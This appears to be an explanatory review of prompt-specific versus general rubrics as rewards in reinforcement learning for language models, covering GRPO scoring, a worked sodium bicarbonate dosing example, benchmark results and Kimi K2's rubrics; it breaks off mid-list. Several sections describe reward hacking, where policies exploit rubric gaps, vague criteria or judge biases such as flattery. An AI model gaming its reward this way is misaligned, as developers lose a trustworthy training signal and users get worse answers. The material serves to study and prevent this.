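# Prompt-specific rubrics versus one general rubric as rewards for training language models

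## Rubric rewards and the two ways to write them

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains large language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. A second language model grades each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an examiner's unspoken sense of quality into explicit standards that another examiner can apply.

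Developers can write a rubric in two basic ways. A prompt-specific rubric covers a single prompt (one question or instruction), and for a medical question it might name the correct dose. A general rubric applies the same broad criteria to every prompt, such as accuracy, completeness and concision. Both kinds produce a score that stands in for quality, and training optimizes the model for that score over hundreds of steps. If the rubric gives too much credit for something, the model will tend to produce more of it. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches is about which kind of rubric does this less, and what each gives too much credit for.

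In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe explains why rubrics are useful for tasks that a simple program cannot check. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known result or run a set of tests, which gives a reward that is hard to cheat. Medical advice and creative writing have no such check. The older solution for these tasks is a reward model, a network that learns from many human comparisons to give each answer a single score. People cannot tell from that score what the model rewards, but they can at least read the criteria in a rubric.

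### From a checklist to a reward

The model being trained is the policy, and the model that grades its answers is the judge (some papers say verifier). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. There were about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. A stronger model wrote a separate rubric for each prompt and could see a trusted answer while doing so. The policy then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge graded all of them.

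Each criterion j in the rubric has a weight w_j that reflects its importance. The judge returns c_j = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and c_j = 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earns:

r = (Σ w_j c_j) / (Σ w_j)

Scores range from 0, for an answer that meets none of the criteria, to 1, for an answer that meets all of them. The usual check on a mathematics problem is a special case with one criterion, "the final answer is correct", which has a weight of 1.

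Some rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. The simple formula handles these badly because the positive and negative weights partly cancel in the denominator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that adds the absolute value of a negative weight when the fault is absent, then divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

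Gunjal and colleagues call this procedure explicit aggregation. The judge evaluates each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric at once, with labels such as "essential" or "optional" on the criteria, and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. Explicit aggregation leaves a record of which criteria earned the points. With implicit aggregation, the developer doesn't have to choose numerical weights but must rely on the judge to weigh the criteria against each other.

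The rewards then have to change the policy. Most of the work on rubrics uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to predict how much reward an answer should expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group as the yardstick. For each answer i in a group it computes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

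Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far a single update can move the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than other methods, because its signal comes entirely from comparing each answer with others to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

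GRPO scores all the answers in a group with the same rubric, so dividing their scores by the rubric's total weight scales the mean, the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels out of the advantage. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't have to mean the same thing on every prompt, but the rubric does have to distinguish between the answers the policy actually gives to one prompt. If every answer in the group earns the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however much the answers differ in quality.

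### Between one rubric for everything and one for each prompt

The general rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments has four criteria: correct information, a full answer, concision and practical help. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) instead generated separate rubrics for 101,847 questions, with 1,108,163 criteria in total, or about eleven per question.

HealthBench, a benchmark that appears throughout this research, is also prompt-specific. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and a judge grades a model's reply to each one against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Chen and colleagues count 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians.

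Several approaches fall between these two. One is to write a single rubric per task. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews of scientific papers, tests a fixed rubric that covers the task's general requirements but not the particular weakness under review or the evidence in the paper. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with tasks on graphical computer interfaces, starts from a rubric for the category of task and adds at most two criteria for the individual instruction. Each added criterion must be based on an explicit phrase, value or constraint in the instruction, and the generator doesn't have to add any.

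A rubric can even be narrower than a single prompt. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model compares two answers to the same prompt, identifies how they differ, and writes weighted criteria for that pair alone. It then scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2. Even this design, the most specific of all, depends on a general text, a fixed "meta-rubric" that specifies how the model should write the criteria and which failures it may never excuse.

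Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe both general and specific rubrics in terms of probability. A general set of principles is a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), fixed before anyone sees a prompt. A rubric for a domain D comes from P(R|D), and a rubric for a prompt x comes from P(R|x). On this view, the two kinds of rubric differ only in how much information they are conditioned on. The notation also suggests a weakness of prompt-specific rubrics, which is that most methods draw only one per prompt and treat it as final. Shan and Shao describe the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to that single, brittle estimate.

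### Reward hacking and its three sources

Reward hacking means raising the training reward while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Researchers detect it by comparing the proxy reward, which is the score used in training, with the gold score, which comes from a stronger evaluator not used in training. The terms go back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Optimizing a policy against a smaller model first raised the large model's score and then lowered it.

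Rubric rewards can follow the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the proxy score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much to run and would be too expensive to grade every training answer, supplied the gold score. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. The training rubrics were nominally prompt-specific, but many of their criteria, such as "well-organized", were templates that recurred across prompts, so a rubric's label doesn't reliably show how specific it is.

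Both judges in that experiment graded against the same criteria, so the gap between them reflects how they applied the rubric and cannot reveal what the rubric left out. To separate these two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues first compare the training judge with a panel of three stronger judges on the same rubrics. They then add rubric-free judges, which compare answers for overall quality. If strong judges with the rubric and strong judges without it prefer different answers, the rubric itself is probably the problem.

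A rubric can be faulty in two ways, which brings the sources of reward hacking to three. The first is a coverage gap, where no criterion scores a quality or fault that matters. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the answer earns full marks. A gap can also leave a merit unrewarded. In an example from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide rewards only the mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that adds a useful point about how specific the reaction is gets no credit for it.

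A rubric error is a criterion that is false, irrelevant, redundant or too vague, so meeting it does not make the answer better. *RubricArmor* gives the example of a criterion that requires a definition of convergence but does not include the correct one, so a wrong definition passes.

The remaining source is judge error, a wrong verdict on a sound criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found many cases in which a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. Judges also have consistent biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to study how policies come to exploit them.

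It is not always clear whether a scoring error comes from the rubric or the judge. If a judge accepts any bulleted list as "well-organized", the criterion may be too vague or the judge too lenient. The distinction still matters because the two problems need different fixes. A better judge can't make up for a missing criterion, and if the judge is weak, adding criteria may only lead to more scoring errors.

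### One medical question under both rubrics

An example from the appendix of *Rubrics as Rewards* shows how the two kinds of rubric differ. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. His base deficit, a measure of how much acid-neutralizing base the blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). The task is to calculate how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours.

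The reference answer multiplies base deficit, body weight and 0.3 to get 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. It advises against giving that amount at once, because rapid overcorrection is harmful, and recommends about 150 mEq over the four hours.

Consider two answers. Answer A applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends the full 780 mEq immediately. Answer B gives the right dose for the right reasons, but pads the text and adds a false claim, say that the infusion puts no sodium into the blood. Both answers, and the verdicts on them below, are illustrations and not experimental data. The rubric has six positive criteria with a total weight of 22. (A seventh, a pitfall with a weight of −1, stays out of the sum here.)

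| Prompt-specific criterion, abridged | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the safer dose | 3 | no | yes |
| Reads the base deficit as severe and calling for caution | 2 | no | yes |
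| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | 22 | 8/22 ≈ 0.36 | 22/22 = 1.0 |

Gunjal and colleagues replaced the printed numbers in their training runs with a fixed weight for each label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. These weights would give Answer A 1.7/4.4, or about 0.39, so the result hardly changes.

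The four general criteria carry equal weight. Answer A's score now depends on what the judge knows about bicarbonate.

| General criterion, abridged | Answer A, judge does not know the safe dose | Answer A, judge knows it | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no factual errors | yes | no | no |
| Answers all essential parts | yes | yes | yes |
| Concise | yes | yes | no |
| Practical and genuinely helpful | yes | no | yes |
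| **Reward** | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Answer B gets a perfect score on the specific rubric because of a coverage gap, since none of the six criteria mentions length or errors outside the listed points. Answer A's perfect score on the general rubric comes from a judge error. The criterion about factual errors is sound, but the judge lacks a fact it needs to apply it, which flips two of the four verdicts and changes half the reward.

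The specific rubric supplies the fact, but a careless judge can still misapply it. Answer A does show the steps to 780 mEq, and a judge that overlooked the second half of that criterion would raise its score to 11/22, or 0.5. An error in the rubric could distort the scores more. If the model that wrote the rubric had mistakenly put 780 mEq in the dosing criterion, a judge that followed the rubric faithfully would raise Answer A's score to 13/22 and lower Answer B's to 17/22, making the rewards wrong.

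A third answer, C, is correct, complete and brief, and scores 1.0 on both rubrics. If all three answers are in one GRPO group, the specific rubric gives A an advantage of about −1.41 and gives B and C +0.71 each. Training then discourages A's overdose, but it reinforces B, with its padding and false claim, as strongly as C. Under the general rubric, if the judge doesn't know the safe dose, A gets +0.71, the same as C, and B gets −1.41. C gets a higher advantage than both other answers only if the judge using the general rubric knows the safe dose, in which case C gets +1.41 and A and B get −0.71 each.

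## The case for a rubric written for each prompt

The specific rubric in the bicarbonate example works because it contains the safe dose. Advocates of prompt-specific rubrics think most open-ended prompts are similar, in that a good answer depends on particular facts, steps or constraints that change from one prompt to the next. A judge given only the criterion "correct and complete" has to work out what these are for each prompt.

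Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* that user instructions are too varied for a few principles chosen in advance, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, to cover everything that matters in grading. They describe a checklist as a mixture of evaluators drawn from an unlimited pool, with a different selection for each instruction. Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubric Is All You Need* that instructors already mark programming exercises with question-specific rubrics, while earlier automated graders relied on generic headings such as correctness and syntax.

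Another argument for prompt-specific rubrics is that they leave the judge less work to do. Training on a judge's scores relies on answers being easier to check than to write, a difference known as the generator-verifier gap. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the gap shrinks if the judge must first decide which aspects of an answer matter. The judge had to solve the bicarbonate problem itself when it used the general rubric, but only had to find a number in the text when it used the specific one. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's work even further by giving it only one criterion and the answer, without the prompt. No judge could apply "answers all essential parts of the question" without knowing what the question was.

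General criteria also tend to be ones that nearly every competent answer meets. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, give a mathematical account of why this matters. They treat each criterion as a vote on which of two answers is better. Suppose each vote has an edge μ over guessing and noise with variance σ², and the noise in any two votes has correlation ρ. For m criteria with equal weights, their bound on the chance that the total favours the wrong answer reduces to:

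P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ · mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)))

A criterion that both answers meet doesn't help tell them apart, so it has no edge. Extra criteria help if they have an edge and don't repeat one another. When ρ is zero, the exponent grows in proportion to m, but any positive correlation limits how large it can get. The formula applies to both broad and prompt-specific criteria, but broad ones usually lose their edge once all the answers are reasonably good, which is the argument for writing criteria for each prompt.

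### Writing criteria from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a good rubric:

- It should rest on expert guidance, from a human expert or a trusted substitute, about the facts and reasoning a correct answer needs.
- It should cover several dimensions of quality, including style and safety, and name common or dangerous errors.
- It should give more weight to the criteria that matter more, so that factual correctness outweighs polish.
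- Each criterion should be self-contained, so that a judge can apply it without outside knowledge.

Because of the last requirement, the judge doesn't have to guess, but whoever writes the rubric has to supply the missing knowledge. Few datasets come with expert rubrics, so Gunjal and colleagues used reference answers in place of an expert. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the science ones.

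The writing model receives the question, the reference answer and instructions to produce 7 to 20 criteria, depending on the question's complexity. Each criterion has a short title, a one-sentence description, a weight and one of four labels. "Essential" criteria (weight 5) are facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid. "Important" criteria (3 or 4) cover key reasoning, completeness or clarity, and "Optional" criteria (1 or 2) cover style or extra depth. "Pitfall" criteria (−1 or −2) describe mistakes or omissions that are likely on this prompt. One sample criterion in the instructions requires the answer to identify non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan for stones in the ureter. According to the instructions, the reference answer may not be exhaustive and should serve only as guidance.

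The training runs with explicit aggregation instead used a fixed weight for each label, with 0.9 for pitfalls. Pitfalls are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by not making the mistake. Avoiding a pitfall therefore counts for more than meeting an "Important" criterion.

The finished medical rubrics average about 7.5 criteria, near the bottom of the range set in the instructions. About 31% of the criteria are essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 13% pitfalls. The reference answers don't always contain enough material for a whole rubric. In one chemistry example, the reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria restates that sentence, so the model had to get the other six from the wording of the question and its own knowledge.

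### Extracting a checklist from an instruction

Viswanathan and colleagues work without reference answers. Their checklist consists of yes/no questions about an answer, and ideally an answer is acceptable if and only if every reply is "yes". They want the questions to follow naturally from the instruction and cover most of what matters. They also want each question to be objective and test only one thing, because rewarding a bad answer often does more damage in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one.

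The direct way to get a checklist is to show a model the instruction and ask for one, but the list may only repeat the instruction in pieces. An alternative, called the candidate-based method, starts from flawed answers. Four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each attempt the instruction. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads the attempts and writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail, giving each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

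The team compared the two methods by hand on 50 instructions and preferred the candidate-based checklist in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%. The candidate-based lists scored higher for testing one thing at a time (90 to 68) and for coverage (82 to 74). GPT-4o rated checklists for all 500 instructions in the same benchmark and also chose the candidate-based ones more often overall (51.2% to 40.6%). But it scored the direct lists higher for coverage (69.2 to 64.8), so it is unclear whether reading flawed answers helps a model identify more requirements.

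Viswanathan and colleagues then wrote candidate-based checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and added one universal requirement to every list. They turned the checklists into training data in four steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each instruction, with enough randomness in the sampling to make them differ.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, now acting as the judge, gives each answer a score from 0 to 100 on each checklist item. It does this 25 times, and the average becomes the score.
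3. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a required keyword appears, a model writes that program. A pass counts as 100 and a failure as 0, and the result is averaged with the judge's score. The model has instructions to write code only when it is certain the check will be exact.
4. The importance weights combine the item scores into one score per answer. The team keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and labels the higher-scoring answer "chosen" and the other "rejected".

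The policy then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so the size of the gap between their scores affects which pairs are selected but not the update. Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors when each item received 25 scores, and 40 hours when each received five.

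One of their examples shows what a checklist can add. The judge scored two answers to an instruction to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One was a good translation, and the other was a garbled string in several languages. With a nearly identical prompt but no checklist, the judge gave both answers 100. The checklist has two equally weighted items: whether the text is in Spanish, and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. With the checklist, the judge gave the good answer 95.2 and the garbled one 0. The program passed both answers. If the program covered only the first item, the garbled answer would get 50 on that item and 0 on the other, for a total of 25, against about 96 for the good translation. This is one hand-picked case, but the judge could clearly recognize the fault and did so only when a criterion pointed to it.

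### Predicting which answer experts prefer

Researchers can test a rubric without training a policy on it. They take pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, score both with the rubric, and count how often the better answer scores higher.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, did this for "deep research" reports, the long, cited reports that AI agents compile from many web searches. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, with both reports in a pair answering the same query. A filter had kept only the two best candidates per query, so the choices were hard. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared the reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and a majority vote decided the label. A tenth of the data, fewer than 600 pairs, served as the test set.

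Their main method trains a model to write rubrics. The model writes a weighted rubric for a query, and a judge uses it to score two reports, one of which experts preferred. The model gets +1 if the preferred report scores higher and −1 if it does not. It also loses a point if the rubric is malformed and gains up to four points for the rubric's design, as rated by another model. GRPO then reinforces the rubrics that earned higher rewards.

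| Method (accuracy, %) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric, each report scored alone | 60.28 | 57.49 | 53.83 | 54.01 |
| Model prompted to write a rubric for the query | 60.80 | 59.23 | 56.09 | 58.54 |
| Model trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | – | – | 59.76 | 59.58 |
| Model trained on expert preferences, as above | – | – | 65.16 | 65.68 |

With a human-written general rubric, the preferred report scored higher in only 48.78% of pairs, about the same as guessing. The best learned rubrics did almost 17 points better, a gap far too large to be sampling noise.

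The reports and expert labels are the same throughout, but the rubrics differ in more than specificity. The learned generators trained on thousands of choices by the same group of experts, while the general rubric came from another team's benchmark and nobody adjusted it to these preferences. A fairer comparison is with the rubrics GPT-5 wrote when prompted, since these didn't draw on the preference data either. They beat the general rubric by 12 points. But GPT-5 did almost as well with no rubric at all, a difference of about three pairs. So this general rubric made GPT-5 do worse than it did with no rubric, and specific rubrics barely helped the strongest model until expert preferences shaped them. Weaker models gained more from prompted rubrics, up to 4.5 points. The study doesn't include a general rubric fitted to the same preferences, which would have shown how much of the remaining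 gain comes from specificity.

The 48.78% accuracy may also make the general rubric look worse than it was, because the measure counts a tie as a failure. On average, the general rubric scored the preferred reports higher by 0.192 standard deviations of the score gap. If the gaps followed a bell curve, that would correspond to an accuracy of about 58%, and ties could account for much of the difference. The experts also had only general guidance, which was to weigh alignment with the query, usefulness, completeness and coherence. But they could work out what each query required as they read, and a specific rubric is supposed to do that for the judge.

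Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Lv and colleagues describe that rate as a practical ceiling on accuracy. The true ceiling is probably higher, because a majority vote varies less than one expert's choice.

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, isolate the effect of specificity better. They used HealthBench, which has human-written criteria at several levels of detail, and had Qwen models judge the same pairs of answers under four conditions. The judges had no rubric, five general criteria (accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following), 37 criteria that recur across many conversations, or the criteria physicians wrote for that conversation. They checked each criterion separately, or gave one overall score when they had no rubric.

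The judges picked the better answer most often with the conversation-specific criteria, though the 37 shared criteria also beat having no rubric. With coarser criteria, the judges produced many ties because they often marked both answers as satisfactory. In GRPO, a group of tied answers gives the policy no training signal, so these ties support the argument that general criteria stop separating better answers from worse ones.

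This comparison holds the judges and the answers fixed, and it doesn't depend on a model's skill at writing rubrics. However, physicians wrote the good answers, while a Qwen model wrote the bad ones under instructions to satisfy rubrics from other, randomly chosen conversations. A conversation-specific rubric should easily catch answers written to meet the wrong criteria. Answers that one policy gives to the same prompt will usually differ in subtler ways, so the advantage of specific rubrics could be smaller in training.

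Pathak and colleagues had the same group of models vote on marks for 150 student submissions to 25 algorithm programming problems, once with a question-specific rubric and once with a general one. The correlation with human marks was 0.825 with the specific rubrics and 0.562 with the general one. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.646 with the specific rubrics and 0.156 with the general one. The specific rubrics list alternative solutions, each with its own steps and marks. For example, a student can check whether two words are anagrams by counting letters in one table, counting them in two, or sorting both words. Before the models marked a submission with a specific rubric, a model identified which solution the student had used, so the two conditions differed in this extra step as well as in the rubric.

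On a second set, 80 submissions to one Java exam question, the specific rubric had no clear advantage (0.900 against 0.904). The exam gave students detailed step-by-step instructions and their solutions varied little, so the question already contained most of what the rubric would have added for the judge. Human graders had used the specific rubrics to mark both sets, which favours those rubrics. But this bias produced no gap on the exam, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference on the algorithm problems.

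Gunjal and colleagues tested judges of different sizes on 3,027 pairs of answers from HealthBench, each with a physician-approved answer and a version that a model had deliberately made worse. Judges rated both from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric written for the prompt. The rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and the smallest judges gained most, as expected if specific criteria supply knowledge that a judge lacks. Rubrics helped less when the model writing them had not seen a reference answer. But the reference answer was probably the same physician-approved text that the judge was supposed to prefer, which would have given rubrics written from it an unusual advantage. The test did not include a general rubric, so it only supports using specific criteria over using none.

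### When the writer sees only the prompt

In most of these successes, the rubric was based on something beyond the prompt: a reference answer, a physician's knowledge or a record of expert choices. Results are much weaker when a model writes the criteria from the prompt alone. Shen and colleagues measured this on JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on PPE, which has about 10,200 answer pairs with human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. The same model wrote the rubric and judged the answers.

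| Rubric (accuracy, %) | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Same, then refined | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone made both judges 10 to 16 points less accurate. Adding sample answers recovered most of that loss, but in three of the four columns the judge was still slightly more accurate without a rubric. Only refinement improved accuracy consistently. It splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet, discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, removes duplicates and gives overlapping criteria less weight.

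Rubrics written from the prompt alone are often generic. Dhole and Agichtein give the example of a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. A rubric written by physicians gives credit for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby. The rubric a model wrote from the prompt alone gives credit for "specific red flags" and clear steps for contacting emergency services. Across 300 conversations, scores from such rubrics had a rank correlation of 0.426 with scores from the physicians' rubrics. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations raised this to 0.545.

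Checklists are also less accurate than trained reward models at predicting preferences. Viswanathan and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, using checklists written by a model that had seen no sample or reference answers. The checklists' accuracy was 88.5% on reasoning and 71.4% on safety, while the reward model Skywork-27B reached 98.1% and 93.0%. They argue that accuracy on such tests is a poor guide to how well a reward trains a policy. If they are right, the favourable accuracy results for specific rubrics are also weaker evidence that those rubrics work well in training.

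*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of generating checklists with judge models of eight sizes. Using checklists for selected questions tended to help when the judge compared two answers, but the benefit was less consistent when it scored answers one at a time. Most rubric training needs answers scored one at a time, because GRPO uses a separate score for each answer.

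By October 2026, better pipelines had narrowed the gap between generated and expert rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues give a model a strong model's answers, have it draft five rubrics, and keep the draft whose criteria best separate those answers from a weaker model's. Further steps add missing requirements and remove criteria that an evasive answer could meet. These rubrics ranked answers from leading models in an order 9% closer to that of expert rubrics than the best competing method's rubrics did, in a comparison that included the generator from Lv and colleagues. Because the expert rubrics were also prompt-specific, the result measures how well a model can imitate an expert writing for one prompt. It does not show whether a good general rubric would have ranked the answers just as well.

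## The case for one general rubric

With a general rubric, a developer writes a few criteria once, colleagues debate the wording, and the judge applies the same text to every prompt, including prompts nobody anticipated. Defenders of general rubrics argue that, even if broad criteria carry less information about any one question, developers can read everything they are rewarding and correct the criteria when the policy starts to exploit them.

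### Four criteria or a million

The general rubric that Gunjal and colleagues tested has four criteria. The ARES dataset, built by Li and colleagues, has 1,108,163 criteria for 101,847 prompts. At one minute per criterion, a reviewer would need about 18,500 hours to read them all, or a little over nine years of full-time work. The same reviewer could read and dispute the four general criteria in an afternoon.

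In practice, models check prompt-specific rubrics. For ARES, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, reference answers and rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked whether each criterion was well formed, whether the rubric covered the question's main requirements, and whether the weights were valid and varied enough. It also checked the reference answers against the source documents. Checks like these catch malformed rubrics, but they can miss mistakes in the source documents and mistakes that both models share.

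Developers could read a random sample instead. About 400 criteria would be enough to estimate the share of bad ones to within five percentage points. Developers would then know roughly how many errors there are, but not where. If only 1% of the ARES criteria were wrong, there would still be about 11,000 bad criteria, which would affect roughly one rubric in ten if scattered at random. Developers would have to find and fix each one separately, whereas one edit to a general rubric corrects it for every prompt.

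An error in a general rubric affects every prompt, so it pushes the policy in the same wrong direction in every update, whereas a wrong dose in one medical rubric has little effect beyond that question. General rubrics should contain fewer errors, but each one does more damage and is easier for the policy to learn. A defender of general rubrics can reply that people are more likely to notice a fault repeated across 100,000 prompts. Errors in model-written prompt-specific rubrics are also unlikely to be independent, because one model writes them all and repeats its habits. A policy could learn to exploit the recurring templates in the *Rubric Dropout* rubrics just as it would a general criterion, and a developer would have no single text to edit.

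Someone who has read a rubric may also still not know how a judge will apply it. The criterion "Correct, with no factual errors" is easy to approve, but its effect depends on what the judge knows, as the bicarbonate example showed.

Extending a general rubric to another 100,000 prompts takes no extra work, while prompt-specific methods have to generate another 100,000 rubrics. This difference matters most when there is no reference answer or expert for the prompts. Shen and colleagues found that prompt-specific rubrics were worse than no rubric under these conditions. A general rubric can also be badly written, but each new prompt-specific rubric is another opportunity for error.

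### Faults that matter in every answer

Some faults, most clearly false claims and padding, make an answer worse whatever the question. The specific rubric missed both in the bicarbonate example. The writer of a prompt-specific rubric can list a few likely mistakes, but can't foresee every false statement a policy might add. A general criterion against factual errors covers every false statement the judge can recognize.

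Such criteria can be precise. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on reward hacking with rubrics, sets out seven-point scales for both faults. On the scale for correctness, an answer gets 7 if it has no detectable errors, 5 if it has one or two incorrect claims, 3 if it has three or four, and 1 if it has five or more. On the scale for necessity, an answer gets 7 if removing any part would noticeably weaken it, 4 if several parts could go, and 1 if it is full of repetition or boilerplate.

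A judge can apply both scales to medicine, law or cookery without anyone writing a new criterion. Because the first scale counts errors rather than their share of all claims, it also discourages the policy from adding doubtful claims to a long answer. However, a third scale in the set measures how much of the prompt-specific rubric the answer covers. *Eat Your Precision* therefore supports adding general criteria to specific ones more than it supports using general criteria alone.

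### From Constitutional AI to Kimi K2

Fixed criteria came before rubric-based reinforcement learning. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which trained a model to be harmless using a short list of written principles. A model compared each pair of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle chosen at random, whatever the prompt. A preference model trained on these choices supplied the reward. UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, used four principles for all its prompts: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 scored answers on each principle, and developers turned the scores into preference pairs for training.

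Chen and colleagues count Constitutional AI among the early efforts to replace unspoken ideas of quality with explicit criteria. They also cite Gupta and colleagues, who showed that fixed rubrics approximate complex reward functions poorly. Chen and colleagues say that such results encouraged a move to more adaptive criteria.

Fixed criteria nevertheless had a part in one of the largest open-model training runs of 2025. Kimi K2 is a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company trained it on tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. K2 wrote several answers to a prompt, and K2 in a second role, as critic, compared them in pairs and ranked them. The critic consulted three groups of rubrics:

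- Core rubrics express the values that Moonshot wants the assistant to have in every conversation. DigitalOcean lists them as clarity, conversational fluency and objective interaction. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the first asks whether an answer is succinct while still fully addressing what the user wanted.
- Prescriptive rubrics aim to eliminate reward hacking. They rule out opening an answer with praise and justifying the answer's own merits.
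- Rubrics written by Moonshot's data team cover particular kinds of instruction.

The prescriptive rubrics are a good example of what general criteria can do. Flattery and self-justification may sway a judge whatever the prompt is about. A developer who notices such a trick halfway through training can add one line to a fixed rubric. With prompt-specific rubrics, the developer would have to revise every rubric or add a general rule on top of them.

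K2 is only a partial example, though. Its third group of rubrics is more specific, and Moonshot made some rubrics mandatory but let the critic weigh most of them against its own "internal priors". Someone who read all the rubrics would still not know exactly what the critic rewarded, which weakens the audit argument. Moonshot also kept retraining the critic during the run, using results from tasks with checkable answers. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models on the LMSYS Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. That result reflects all of K2's training, so it only shows that general criteria can be part of a successful large run.

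### Learning a general rubric from 70 comparisons

A weakness of the general rubrics so far, including the one that did badly in Lv and colleagues' test, is that somebody simply chose them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, learn a general rubric from preference data, in three stages:

1. A model reads two answers to a prompt, knowing which one people preferred, and writes criteria that explain the choice. A judge then compares the answers using those criteria. If it picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times.
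2. An algorithm pools the criteria from many pairs and selects a set with little overlap.
3. A model arranges the selected criteria under five broad headings, with specific checks under each.

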